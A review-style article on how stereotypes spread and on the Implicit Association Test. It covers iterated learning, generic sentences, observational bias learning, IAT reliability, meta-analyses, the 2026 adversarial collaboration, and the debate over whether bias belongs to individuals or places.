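Now let the first speaker reject the stereotype. The first learner hears the neutral remark 80% of the time and the stereotyped one 20% of the time, so she ends up with the stereotype with a probability of 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.48. Repeating the calculation gives the probability for each later learner:

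| Learner | First speaker rejects the stereotype | First speaker holds the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Both chains approach 0.70, which is the learners' prior. At each step, about two thirds of the first speaker's remaining influence disappears and the prior replaces it. Once the probability reaches 0.70, it stays there, because a learner then hears the stereotyped remark 62% of the time and the neutral one 38% of the time, and 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 comes to 0.70.

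Clearer communication slows this process but doesn't change its end point. With 5% noise, the fourth learner would have only a 0.44 probability of holding the stereotype, but the probability would still approach 0.70 for later learners. According to *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths was the first to prove the general result, by treating the sequence of learners as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before.

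When people in experiments learn from one another in a chain, what they pass on tends to drift towards common patterns. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky had chains of people learn how one quantity varies with another. Whatever relationship the first person saw, later learners drifted towards a few simple ones, especially a rising straight line. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, chains of people who learned invented colour words moved towards the kinds of colour vocabulary found in real languages. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* finds that image and text generators also drift when they take each other's output as input.

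The result depends heavily on the assumption that people sample their beliefs. It changes if each learner instead adopts whichever belief is more probable and noise rises to 40%. Even after a neutral remark, the stereotype then has a probability of 0.28/0.46, or 0.61, so the learner adopts it whatever she hears. Everyone after the first speaker holds the stereotype, although the prior was only 0.7. With 20% noise, each learner would believe the last remark she heard, and the probability of holding the stereotype would settle at 0.5 along the chain.

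*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that weak biases in learners can produce near-universal features of languages. If stereotypes work the same way, we can infer little about how strongly any individual leans towards a stereotype from the fact that everyone in their society knows it.

The simplest model also fits the gender experiments imperfectly. It predicts the biggest jump at the first step and smaller ones later. But Dallimore and colleagues found that the first participants added almost no stereotyped traits to what they had learned (0.7 percentage points), while the fourth added 4.5 points. Perhaps participants drew on their expectations about women and men only once the material hinted that sex was relevant, which a model with a fixed prior doesn't account for.

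A prior can be learned. The students who learned about aliens seem to have started with only a general expectation that similar-looking creatures have similar characters. Those who learned about office workers also started with stereotypes that they must have picked up earlier, many of them presumably in childhood.

### Sentences about whole groups

Much of what children hear about social groups comes in generic sentences, such as "girls like pink". A generic sentence doesn't specify how many members of the group it applies to, so people can keep believing it however many exceptions they meet. It may also suggest that the trait comes from a deep, natural quality that members of the group share and that makes them what they are. Psychologists call the belief in such a quality essentialism.

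In 2012 the psychologists Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested whether generic sentences spread essentialism. They invented a group of people called Zarpies, who varied in race, age and sex so that the group matched no familiar category. Four-year-olds and adults who heard generic sentences about Zarpies were more likely to think of them as a distinct natural kind than those who heard the same facts about individual Zarpies. In another experiment, parents who were led to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies used more generic sentences when discussing them with their children.

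Together these experiments suggest that parents who think of a group as a natural kind speak in generics, and that children who hear generics come to think of the group in the same way. Parents can pass on the belief without stating it or intending to teach it. In a later review, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) add that the effect of a generic sentence sometimes doesn't depend on what it says about the group. In those cases, a parent who replaces an insulting generalisation with a flattering one may still be teaching that the group is different by nature.

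Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, doubt that children who hear generic sentences about a group automatically conclude that its traits are inborn. In a preregistered study, 240 American children aged four to nine heard such sentences about an invented group. The sentences always led them to think that the group's traits were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while the older children attributed biological traits to nature and cultural traits to upbringing.

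In both sets of findings, children take a generic sentence to describe a real pattern. Noyes and Keil show that they don't always explain the pattern by the group's inner nature. Believing that the pattern is real is enough to pass on a stereotype, since a child who thinks that Zarpies are generally afraid of ladybirds will expect the next Zarpie she meets to be afraid of them, whatever she thinks the cause is.

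### Learning by watching

People can also pick up a preference for a group without hearing anything about it. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, Schultner, Lindström and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments in which 1,550 people watched choices that a demonstrator had made in the researchers' earlier money-sharing game. The demonstrator had read the stereotyped descriptions of the two groups, but the observers had not. In each of up to 160 rounds, the demonstrator chose between two players, one from each group, and the chosen player either shared a point or kept it. Both groups shared equally often.

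The observers then chose players themselves, with a cash bonus for picking ones who shared. They preferred generous individuals, but they also tended to choose from the group the demonstrator had favoured. In the first experiment, with 290 students, the correlation between a demonstrator's bias and the observer's was 0.29. When the researchers later showed only strongly biased demonstrators, who chose the favoured group 63% of the time, observers chose it 61% of the time.

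Observers also gave the wrong reason for their preference. In the first experiment, they didn't notice that the demonstrator favoured one group, and instead thought that its members had shared more often. This makes the preference hard to correct, because it feels like a fair conclusion from the evidence. Noticing the bias may not help much either. In the fifth experiment, observers noticed it but still overestimated how often the favoured group had shared.

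To explain this, Schultner and colleagues added a term for the demonstrator's choice to the usual rule for learning from rewards:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value) + κ × (action − old value)

Here α and κ are learning rates. The reward is 1 if the player shares and 0 if not, and the action is 1 if the demonstrator chooses that player. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an observer values a player at 0.5, α is 0.2 and κ is 0.1. The demonstrator chooses the player, who shares nothing. Learning from the reward alone would lower the value to 0.40, but the demonstrator's choice adds 0.05, so the value falls only to 0.45. A player whom the demonstrator often chooses can keep a better reputation than his sharing justifies. In the experiments, rewards had about twice as much influence as the demonstrator's choices.

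In the fourth experiment, some observers saw what both players would have done in every round, including the player whom the demonstrator rejected. They acquired just as much bias as the other observers, so the main cause was not that observers saw too little of the less favoured group, as players in Toma City did.

In one version of the fifth experiment, the researchers told participants that a computer had made "randomly determined selections", although the choices came from biased human demonstrators. JBHE's *Harvard Study Examines How Prejudice is Learned Through Observing Behavior*, a press summary, describes the demonstrator in this version as an AI, but there was no AI system, and participants had no reason to think the computer had used any judgement.

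They acquired the bias even though the computer's random choices contained no information about who was generous. The estimated effect was larger with the computer (1.77) than with a human demonstrator (1.12), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.067). The researchers suggest that people either treated the computer as if it had a mind or paid more attention to whichever player it selected. The experiment doesn't show whether people would learn more or less from an AI they believed to be competent. They might learn more, since observers in the sixth experiment followed a human demonstrator's bias more closely when they thought he was good at reasoning (a correlation of 0.51) than when they thought he was poor at it (0.30).

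In *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009) studied facial expressions and body language in 11 popular American television shows. They muted short clips, cropped out one character and asked white students how warmly the other characters seemed to treat the unseen one. On a scale from −3 to +3, unseen white characters averaged 0.16 and unseen black characters averaged −0.04. The scripts did not differ significantly in how kindly others spoke to the white and black characters.

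White students who watched more of the biased shows also had a stronger preference for white faces on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), with a correlation of 0.28. People with that preference might choose such shows, so the researchers also ran experiments. They showed some white participants silent clips in which white characters were treated more warmly, and showed others the reverse. The first group then had more pro-white IAT scores. Another 22 people watched the clips knowing that they contained a hidden pattern, but did no better than chance when asked which race was treated better.

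These experiments were small, with 62 and 35 participants, and most of the key results only just reached significance, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Another experiment with 56 people found a similar shift on a different indirect test. Clips that favoured black characters lowered prejudice scores on a questionnaire about racial attitudes, but clips that favoured white characters did not raise them. Weisbuch and colleagues think that social norms may have stopped people from admitting to more prejudice.

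The political scientist Diana Mutz raised a different objection in Scientific American. People normally watch whole programmes with the sound on, and she thought everything else in them might outweigh such a subtle influence. The experiments show that a few silent clips can shift an IAT score, at least for a short time.

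## What does the Implicit Association Test measure, and how well does it predict behaviour?

Watching a few silent television clips can shift a person's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), but the shift matters only if the score helps predict how that person treats others. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, trace interest in such tests to a puzzle. By the 1980s, white Americans expressed much less hostility towards black Americans in surveys and experiments, yet wide racial gaps remained in housing, employment, education and health care. Biases that people didn't report could help explain why the gaps remained, but so could the lasting effects of past discrimination, or biases that people knew about and hid. The IAT is therefore most useful if it predicts behaviour better than a questionnaire does, or at least improves on predictions made from the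 questionnaire alone.

### How the test works

An IAT about age might use photographs of young and old faces, along with words such as "joy" and "awful". The participant sorts each item as fast as she can by pressing a left or right key. A typical test has seven blocks:

| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young faces | Old faces | 20 |
| 2 | Good words | Bad words | 20 |
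| 3 | Young faces and good words | Old faces and bad words | 20 |
| 4 | Young faces and good words | Old faces and bad words | 40 |
| 5 | Old faces | Young faces | 40 |
| 6 | Old faces and good words | Young faces and bad words | 20 |
| 7 | Old faces and good words | Young faces and bad words | 40 |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn which key to use. Someone who links old age with bad things should find blocks 3 and 4 easy, because "old" and "bad" share the right-hand key. In blocks 6 and 7 they have different keys, which should slow her down. People tend to do better with whichever pairing they meet first, so researchers usually give half the participants the pairings in the opposite order.

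The D score expresses the slowdown relative to how much the person's response times vary:

D = (mean time for reversed pairing − mean time for matched pairing) / standard deviation of all times

The matched pairing fits the expected association, here young with good. Suppose a woman averages 900 milliseconds on the reversed pairing and 780 on the matched one, and her times have a standard deviation of 240. Her D score is (900 − 780)/240, or 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow people from looking more biased just because all their times are longer. The full procedure discards responses that took more than ten seconds, calculates D separately for the short and long blocks, and averages the results.

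Project Implicit, the non-profit that runs the test online, would tell this woman that she has a "moderate" preference for young people. Its labels start at about 0.15 for a slight preference, 0.35 for moderate and 0.65 for strong, according to figures that the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack quotes on his blog, Replication Index.

Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, treat the slowdown as a measure of how strongly a person associates two concepts. When the test uses good and bad words, it is about liking, so it bears on prejudice more than on stereotypes. To study a stereotype, researchers use attributes such as "career" and "family" instead. Either way, the score doesn't show why the association exists. Someone who links engineers with men may think women make bad engineers, or may have noticed that most engineers are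 men. Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, notes that sceptics think the test may pick up general knowledge of a culture rather than personal prejudice.

### How far to trust one person's score

A reliable test gives a person much the same score each time. Greenwald and Lai put the IAT's average internal consistency (how well the parts of a single test agree) at a respectable 0.80, but the average correlation between scores from two sittings was only 0.50. In a 2017 study by Gawronski and colleagues, the correlation over one to two months was 0.54 for indirect tests and 0.75 for self-report questionnaires. Gawronski (2019) lists the lower stability of indirect tests among the lessons of the field, since many people had assumed that implicit biases were more stable than explicit ones.

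With a reliability of 0.50, a single score is very imprecise. The usual formula for the error in a test score is:

standard error = standard deviation of people's scores × √(1 − reliability)

IAT scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 across people, which gives a standard error of 0.35. For the woman who scored 0.50, a 95% interval for her usual level runs from about −0.19 to 1.19. Her usual preference might be anything from a slight one for old people to a strong one for young people. This calculation treats all change between sittings as error, although some of it could come from real changes in what was on her mind.

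Project Implicit's researchers accept that nobody should use the test to hire staff or choose jurors. The dispute is about what to tell the people who take it. In Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*, Schimmack asks Project Implicit to show a margin of error beside each score. Amy Jin Johnson, its executive director, replied that Project Implicit had expanded its explanations, and she disagreed that the feedback was misleading. Schimmack's request seems reasonable, given how wide the interval is for individual scores. Averages are more precise because random errors largely cancel out, and the mean score of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.016.

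Averaging doesn't remove errors that push everyone's score in the same direction, however, and the way people approach the task may cause one. LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues, in *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, analysed data from 115,601 people on 39 topics with a racing diffusion model. In this model, evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. If seeing the item and pressing the key take a fixed 300 milliseconds, the average response time is roughly:

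time = 300 ms + threshold / rate

The rate measures how easily the right answer comes to mind, and the threshold measures how sure the person wants to be before she presses a key. With a threshold of 1.2 and a rate of 2.5 per second, the woman in the example takes 780 milliseconds. A conflicting association should lower the rate, and if it falls to 2.0, her time rises to 900 milliseconds. But her time also rises to 900 if the rate stays at 2.5 and she raises her threshold to 1.5. If her times vary equally in both cases, her D score is 0.50 either way.

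LaFollette and colleagues found that caution explained a significant part of the differences in D scores that ease of decision did not. People tended to be more cautious with the reversed pairing, which makes them look more biased than they are, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* (2026). The researchers don't think this invalidates the test. People may also become cautious because the reversed pairing conflicts with an association, in which case their caution would partly reflect what the test is meant to measure. But the D score cannot distinguish someone with a strong association from someone who is just very keen to avoid mistakes.

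### Four meta-analyses

A noisy test can still predict behaviour to some extent. Psychologists have pooled the studies several times, and the estimates have mostly gone down.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis led by Greenwald, covered 184 samples with 14,900 people. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions, on topics including politics, shopping and race. Self-reports had a higher average correlation, 0.36. But the IAT had the higher correlation in the 32 samples that dealt with behaviour between black and white people, at 0.24 compared with 0.12 for self-reports. This made the test look indispensable for studying racism, since people may distort their answers about it.

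*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15 between IAT scores and the outcomes studied. These outcomes were of six kinds: behaviour towards other people, judgements of them, policy preferences, response times, brain activity, and small signs such as body language. The IAT predicted all of them poorly except brain activity, and did no better than simple questionnaires.

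Greenwald, Banaji and the psychologist Brian Nosek argued in 2015 that the two estimates differ mainly because Greenwald's team had included only correlations that theory predicted, while Oswald's also included many for which nobody had a clear reason to expect a link. Greenwald's policy is defensible because a test of attitudes shouldn't have to predict everything that happens in a laboratory. But researchers who can decide afterwards which results theory predicted tend to get an inflated average, which is an argument for Oswald's broader policy.

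Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), a team that included Greenwald and Banaji, analysed 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was only about 0.10.

| Meta-analysis | Outcomes | Average correlation with the IAT | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | All topics | 0.27 | 7.5% |
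| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | Black-white behaviour | 0.24 | 5.6% |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Behaviour between groups | 0.10 | 1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. If IAT scores were unrelated to discrimination, half of the people who score above the median on the IAT would also be above the median in discrimination. With a correlation of 0.15 and normally distributed scores, about 55% would be.

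Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11. The results varied greatly with the method. The correlation between the IAT and behaviour averaged 0.37 in 13 samples with the best-matched methods, such as a test and a behaviour that both compared the same two groups, and 0.02 in six samples with the worst-matched methods. The higher figure is fair evidence for the test, but it rests on few samples, and most studies in the collection were far too small to measure a weak correlation well.

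How well the test predicts behaviour may also depend on the version used, though the evidence conflicts. Kurdi and colleagues found that standard IATs predicted behaviour better than variants did. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, compared four tests on 250 outcomes with more than 100,000 people. The best predictor was a variant, the single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group instead of comparing two.

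These correlations do not show that associations cause behaviour. Experiments that change the associations provide better evidence. In 2019 the psychologist Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers had tried to change people's scores on indirect tests. Many of the attempts changed scores, usually by less than 0.35 standard deviations. Behaviour hardly changed, and the changes in scores did not explain the small changes in behaviour that did occur.

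This evidence weakens the case for trying to reduce discrimination by retraining associations. It does not prove that associations have no effect, because most of the studies used a single short session, and a small, temporary change in an association might change behaviour too little to detect.

### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

By this point each side had its own meta-analyses. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tried to settle the dispute with an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who worked on Oswald's critical meta-analysis, and Jordan Axt, who has worked with Project Implicit. The University of Pennsylvania's *Research* page lists the project as a registered report, a format in which reviewers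 judge the plan before the researchers know the results.

The participants were 2,114 white Americans. They answered questionnaires about race and completed four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination, one of which involved trusting a partner with money. They also took four indirect tests:

- the standard race IAT;
- a single-category IAT with only black faces;
- evaluative priming, which measures whether a glimpse of a face speeds up or slows down the sorting of good and bad words;
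- the affect misattribution procedure, in which people see a face and then rate an unfamiliar symbol, and their feelings about the face can colour the rating.

The questionnaires explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about a further 2.5%. This reverses the 2009 finding that the IAT predicted racial behaviour better than self-reports.

The 45% may seem surprisingly high for a questionnaire. It doesn't mean that someone's answers predict 45% of what she will do in a given task. The four tasks were unreliable, so Axt and colleagues used structural equation models, which estimate what several imperfect measures have in common and set aside the rest as error. The models therefore describe a general tendency to discriminate across the tasks. The correction makes a big difference. As an illustration, suppose that bias and discrimination truly correlate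 at 0.30, and that the test has a reliability of 0.5 and the task one of 0.3. The correlation a researcher actually sees is:

0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.12

The uncorrected correlations in the study were small. Those between the race IAT and the four tasks were 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, as reported in Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence*.

Axt and colleagues write that their results allow an optimistic and a pessimistic interpretation. An optimist can point out that a large study, with sceptics on the team, found that indirect tests predict discrimination and improve on predictions from self-reports alone. The study also found partial evidence that the tests predict better for people with weaker executive function (the ability to control one's attention and impulses) or less motivation to control their prejudice. This is what one would expect if associations push people towards discrimination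 and self-control holds them back.

A researcher who wants to know which white Americans discriminate would clearly do better to ask them about race, because 2.5% is very little for that purpose. The optimistic interpretation is about theory, where a small contribution can still matter if it is real.

Both sides agreed that the next step is to study organisations where people have to answer for their decisions. A manager might hide her views from her employer, whereas participants in a research study have little to lose by being candid, so self-reports could lose some of their advantage in these organisations. But having to justify her decisions might also leave the manager less room to act on an association.

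### Did the study measure two things or one?

Axt and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.41 between the implicit attitude behind four indirect tests and the explicit attitude behind the questionnaires, which is low enough to suggest that the two attitudes are different. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, published on Replication Index, Schimmack doubts that the indirect tests measured anything separate from ordinary attitudes and argues that the estimate depends on a questionable assumption about the study's two IATs.

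Under the model's assumptions, the four indirect tests agree only because they all reflect the same implicit attitude. But the factor representing that attitude explained less than 1% of the variance in evaluative priming (loading 0.08, and 0.08² = 0.0064) and about 6% in the affect misattribution procedure (loading 0.25). The factor therefore consisted mostly of what the standard and single-category IATs had in common. Those two tasks are nearly identical, so a person who is cautious or quick at switching between categories could get similar scores on both for reasons unrelated to race, which psychologists call shared method variance. Schimmack compares the two tasks to thermometers in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with one in the shade but both give the wrong temperature.

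The IATs were not the best predictors of discrimination, as they should have been if they were the best measures of bias. The affect misattribution procedure had correlations of 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12 with the four tasks, slightly higher on average than those of the race IAT.

The published model allowed the two questionnaires to share method variance, but not the two IATs. Allowing the IATs to share method variance too leaves the model with no unique solution, so it needs another assumption. Schimmack assumed that the race IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes then rose from 0.41 to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92), and their shared variance rose from 17% to 55%.

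He is right that the lower figure depends on the assumption, which is hard to defend for two such similar tests. But his own figure also needs an assumption, and his interval is entirely below 1, so even by his estimate the two attitudes would overlap heavily without being the same. He also fitted a model with a single attitude behind all 12 measures in the study, and it fitted very well once he let similar tasks share some variance. The data alone aren't enough to choose between these models. A better test would use several indirect tasks that work in quite different ways, so that no two of them could dominate the result.

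Axt and colleagues do not seem to have answered this criticism in print. An AI system wrote the replies that appear under the names of Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji below one of Schimmack's posts. Kate Ratliff and her co-author Smith, who both worked for Project Implicit, did respond to an earlier version of his argument. They object that if the IAT only measured what people already report, people wouldn't be surprised by their results so often. Schimmack answers that a noisy test will surprise many people because it gives them wrong results. He also discusses the reply that the IAT could be useful even if it measures the same attitudes as a questionnaire. That would be true if it measured them better, but the 2026 results suggest that it measures them less well.

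### Whether small effects add up

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that even the lower estimate, a correlation of 0.15, could mean a great deal of discrimination, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. For example, if a career has ten stages, and members of one group have an 80% chance of passing each stage while members of another have a 78% chance, the chance of passing all ten is 10.7% for the first group and 8.3% for the second. The two-point gap at each stage reduces the second group's chance of passing all ten by more than a fifth.

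The arithmetic is sound, but it starts from a difference in how two groups are treated, which a correlation with the IAT doesn't measure. The correlation shows whether people with higher scores discriminate more than people with lower scores. If every employer were equally biased, discrimination could be severe and the correlation would still be zero. Scores could also predict behaviour quite well in a place where the average employer treats both groups alike. The argument further requires the associations to cause the unequal treatment, which Forscher's results give little reason to assume. It does show that a small effect isn't necessarily negligible, but researchers have to measure how people treat the two groups to find out how much discrimination there is.

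### Is "implicit attitude" still a useful idea?

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2021 that psychologists should doubt whether people have implicit attitudes of the kind indirect tests are supposed to reveal. He pointed to anomalies that remain after more than two decades of research: the tests have low validity and low reliability, they predict little, and there is little sign that what they measure affects behaviour. He was criticising a more hopeful 2019 review by Gawronski and the philosophers Michael Brownstein and Alex Madva.

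The three replied in 2022 that the findings are anomalies only if an implicit attitude is a lasting, unconscious trait, and they agree with Machery that the evidence doesn't support that view. In their view, an indirect test captures how a person responds to whatever information is active in her mind at that moment, and she may be fully aware of it. Scores should then change from week to week and predict behaviour only in certain conditions. Gawronski had already argued in 2019 that there was no reason to expect scores to predict behaviour strongly in all circumstances, and no evidence that people are unaware of the contents of their implicit biases.

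Machery was unconvinced by this reply. If the IAT measures passing states, that explains the instability, but it also means the test can't reveal who is secretly prejudiced, which was much of what made it famous. The reply also makes failure easy to excuse, because a researcher who finds no link with behaviour can always say that the conditions were wrong. To avoid this, defenders have to specify the conditions in advance. The 2026 results on self-control are only a start.

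Gawronski and Olivier Corneille argued in 2024 that self-reports are better instruments than the IAT and similar tasks. In a later exchange, they stood by their view that six supposed advantages of implicit measures lack support, while self-reports have three clear advantages. They were not criticising every method that uses response times.

Even if Machery is right about implicit attitudes, people may still discriminate without realising it, because unconscious bias differs from bias on an indirect test, as Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick argue. An experimenter could look for unconscious bias without an IAT by giving managers identical applications from women and men, then asking whether they thought the applicant's sex had influenced them.

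One person's score can change a good deal within weeks, but a community's average stays much the same over time. The idea that scores reflect passing states does not by itself explain this stability, so something must keep bringing the same associations to mind.

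## Do implicit associations belong to persons or to their surroundings?

If one woman's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) drifts within weeks while her community's average stays put, the explanation may lie in the community. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, built a theory on this idea. They started from three puzzles:

- Most groups show an implicit bias on average, but individual scores are unstable.
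- Young children show as much implicit bias as adults. This suggests that people learn it early and keep it, but it is hard to see how something that changes within weeks could last for decades.
- A person's score predicts her own behaviour weakly, while the average score of a county or country is strongly related to disparities there.

Payne and colleagues argue that an implicit bias score mostly reflects which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, which depends on where the person is. Suppose some students walk past a Confederate monument on their way to class. The monument may briefly bring anti-black associations to mind, so students who pass it will tend to score a little higher that day. Other things, such as a conversation, a film or a bad night's sleep, also push each student's score up or down. Averaging the scores cancels out these individual influences but leaves the monument's.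 Payne and colleagues call this the "bias of crowds", after the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's combined guess is more accurate than most of their individual guesses.

On the view that implicit associations belong to surroundings, the people in a sample are largely interchangeable. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, expect a different set of residents from the same town to produce the same average level of implicit bias. Children would match adults because both live in the same surroundings.

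### Campuses and counties

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2016), *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, which tested nine ways of lowering race bias. All nine lowered IAT scores immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. At first, this seemed to show that individuals hold their biases firmly, since each participant appeared to have returned to her own level of bias.

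Vuletich and Payne (2019), in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, reanalysed data on 4,842 participants from 18 university campuses. They found that average bias on the campuses had returned to its earlier levels, but individuals' bias had not. The correlation between the first and second test was 0.72 for campus averages and 0.25 for individuals. Campuses with more signs of structural inequality had higher average bias.

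Vuletich and Payne then assigned the students to random groups in place of their campuses, and the correlation between group averages fell to about the same level as for individuals. Random grouping shrinks lasting differences between people as much as it shrinks noise, so it can't make averages more stable than individual scores. The real campuses must therefore have differed. But the correlation for the real campuses is imprecise because there were only 18 of them, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.89.

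*Historical roots of implicit bias in slavery* (Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi, 2019) compared the share of each county's population that was enslaved in the 1860 US census with IAT scores from more than 2.5 million visitors to Project Implicit's website. White residents today have more pro-white scores where that share was larger, with a correlation of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Black residents show the reverse pattern (−0.16 and −0.59).

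For white residents, the link remained when the researchers controlled for the feelings people reported about each race and for the share of residents who are black today. Slavery did not predict bias about body weight, so these counties are not simply more biased in general. Present inequality seemed to explain part of the link. In counties that had more slavery, black people now make up a larger share of the poor and black children have less upward mobility, and both were associated with higher scores among white residents. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot establish causes, and that inequality and bias may each increase the other.

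The differences between counties are very small compared with the differences between people. The average score of white residents is 0.33 in San Francisco County and 0.37 in Fayette County, Kentucky. That gap of 0.04 is one standard deviation among counties, and about what the model predicts between a county that had no slaves and a hypothetical one where everyone was enslaved. Individual scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the county where someone lives accounts for about 0.6% of the variation between people, or (0.04/0.5)².

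### Links with real disparities

Even such small differences between places correlate with differences in how people fare. *Regional Intergroup Bias* (Calanchini, Hehman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 articles, most of them about race in the United States. In areas where white residents are more biased, police kill disproportionately many black people. In counties where teachers are more biased, schools discipline black students more than white ones. Galvan and Payne add a study of 31 million births, in which the black-white gap in low birth weight was 14% larger in counties with high implicit bias. Morehouse and Banaji treat such correlations as new evidence that the IAT is valid.

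The correlations between regional average IAT scores and racial disparities are evidence that the averages measure something real about places, but they don't show that the associations cause the disparities. Most of the police officers involved did not take the test. A third factor could also produce both the associations and the disparities. *Historical slavery predicts modern mortality gaps between Black and White Americans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which counties with more slavery in 1860 now have wider gaps in death rates, apparently because of economic and educational inequality. If slavery also raised IAT scores, the scores would be correlated with these gaps even if neither affected the other.

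It is also unclear whether implicit bias matters more than the bias people openly express. *Establishing Construct Validity Evidence for Regional Measures* (Hehman, Calanchini and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of counties in which only explicit bias predicted racial gaps in access to health care and in deaths from circulatory disease when the analysis included both kinds. The two are hard to separate in large areas. White residents' implicit and explicit biases had a correlation of 0.85 when averaged by state, compared with 0.22 for individuals.

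Hehman and colleagues also found that average IAT scores were much more stable from year to year for states than for smaller areas. The correlation between white residents' average scores in one year and the next was 0.69 for states, 0.17 for metropolitan areas and 0.03 for counties. Their data contained about 2,200 white test-takers per state per year, but only about 36 per county. When they randomly discarded most of the white respondents, the correlation for states fell to 0.21. The measured stability of an area's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its residents took the test.

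### What averaging does by itself

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that averaging can explain all three puzzles. They think implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with a lot of error. If people in some places are slightly more biased than people elsewhere, averaging enough scores will reveal the difference.

The reliability of an average shows how this works. Let ρ be the share of the variation in individual scores that lies between places, so that 1 − ρ lies between people within the same place or is noise. If a researcher averages k people from each place, the variation between places stays at ρ, while the rest shrinks to (1 − ρ)/k. The reliability of the average is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between places:

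reliability = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

It is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two fresh samples from the same places. Suppose that places account for only 2% of the variation. With 500 people from each place, the reliability is (500 × 0.02)/(1 + 499 × 0.02), or 10/10.98, which is about 0.91. The table also gives the result if places account for 0.6%, as in the rough estimate for counties:

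| People averaged per place | Reliability if places account for 2% | Reliability if places account for 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

An average can therefore be extremely stable even when place hardly matters to any individual's score. The same arithmetic makes averages better predictors than individual scores. Suppose the true level of bias in a place correlates at 0.60 with some disparity there. One resident's score would then correlate with that disparity at only 0.60 × √0.02, or 0.08, while the average score of 500 residents would correlate at 0.60 × √0.91, or 0.57.

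The formula does not depend on why places differ. The 2% could come from monuments and segregated streets, or from residents who learned their attitudes at home and would keep them if they moved. Explicit bias shows the same pattern. At the state level, white residents' stated preferences were even more stable from year to year than their IAT scores, with a correlation of 0.87, but psychologists do not usually infer from this that stated preferences belong to the surroundings.

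Connor and Evers use days of the week to illustrate why the most reliable level of measurement doesn't necessarily show where bias belongs. Project Implicit's visitors score slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. The day accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, while a person's own previous score accounts for 6%. But the daily averages have a test-retest correlation of 0.95 because each combines so many people's scores.

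Connor and Evers also ran a simulation with the campus data, removing the highest scorers from campuses with high averages and the lowest scorers from campuses with low ones. The campus averages became less stable as they removed more people, and they concluded that the stability had come from individuals.

### The reply

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, accept the arithmetic and say they made the same point in 2017. They recommend studying places because averaging removes noise and reveals real differences between places. But they reject the conclusion from the campus simulation. They argue that students who pass the monument every day would score higher on both tests because of the monument, so removing these students removes part of the effect of the surroundings.

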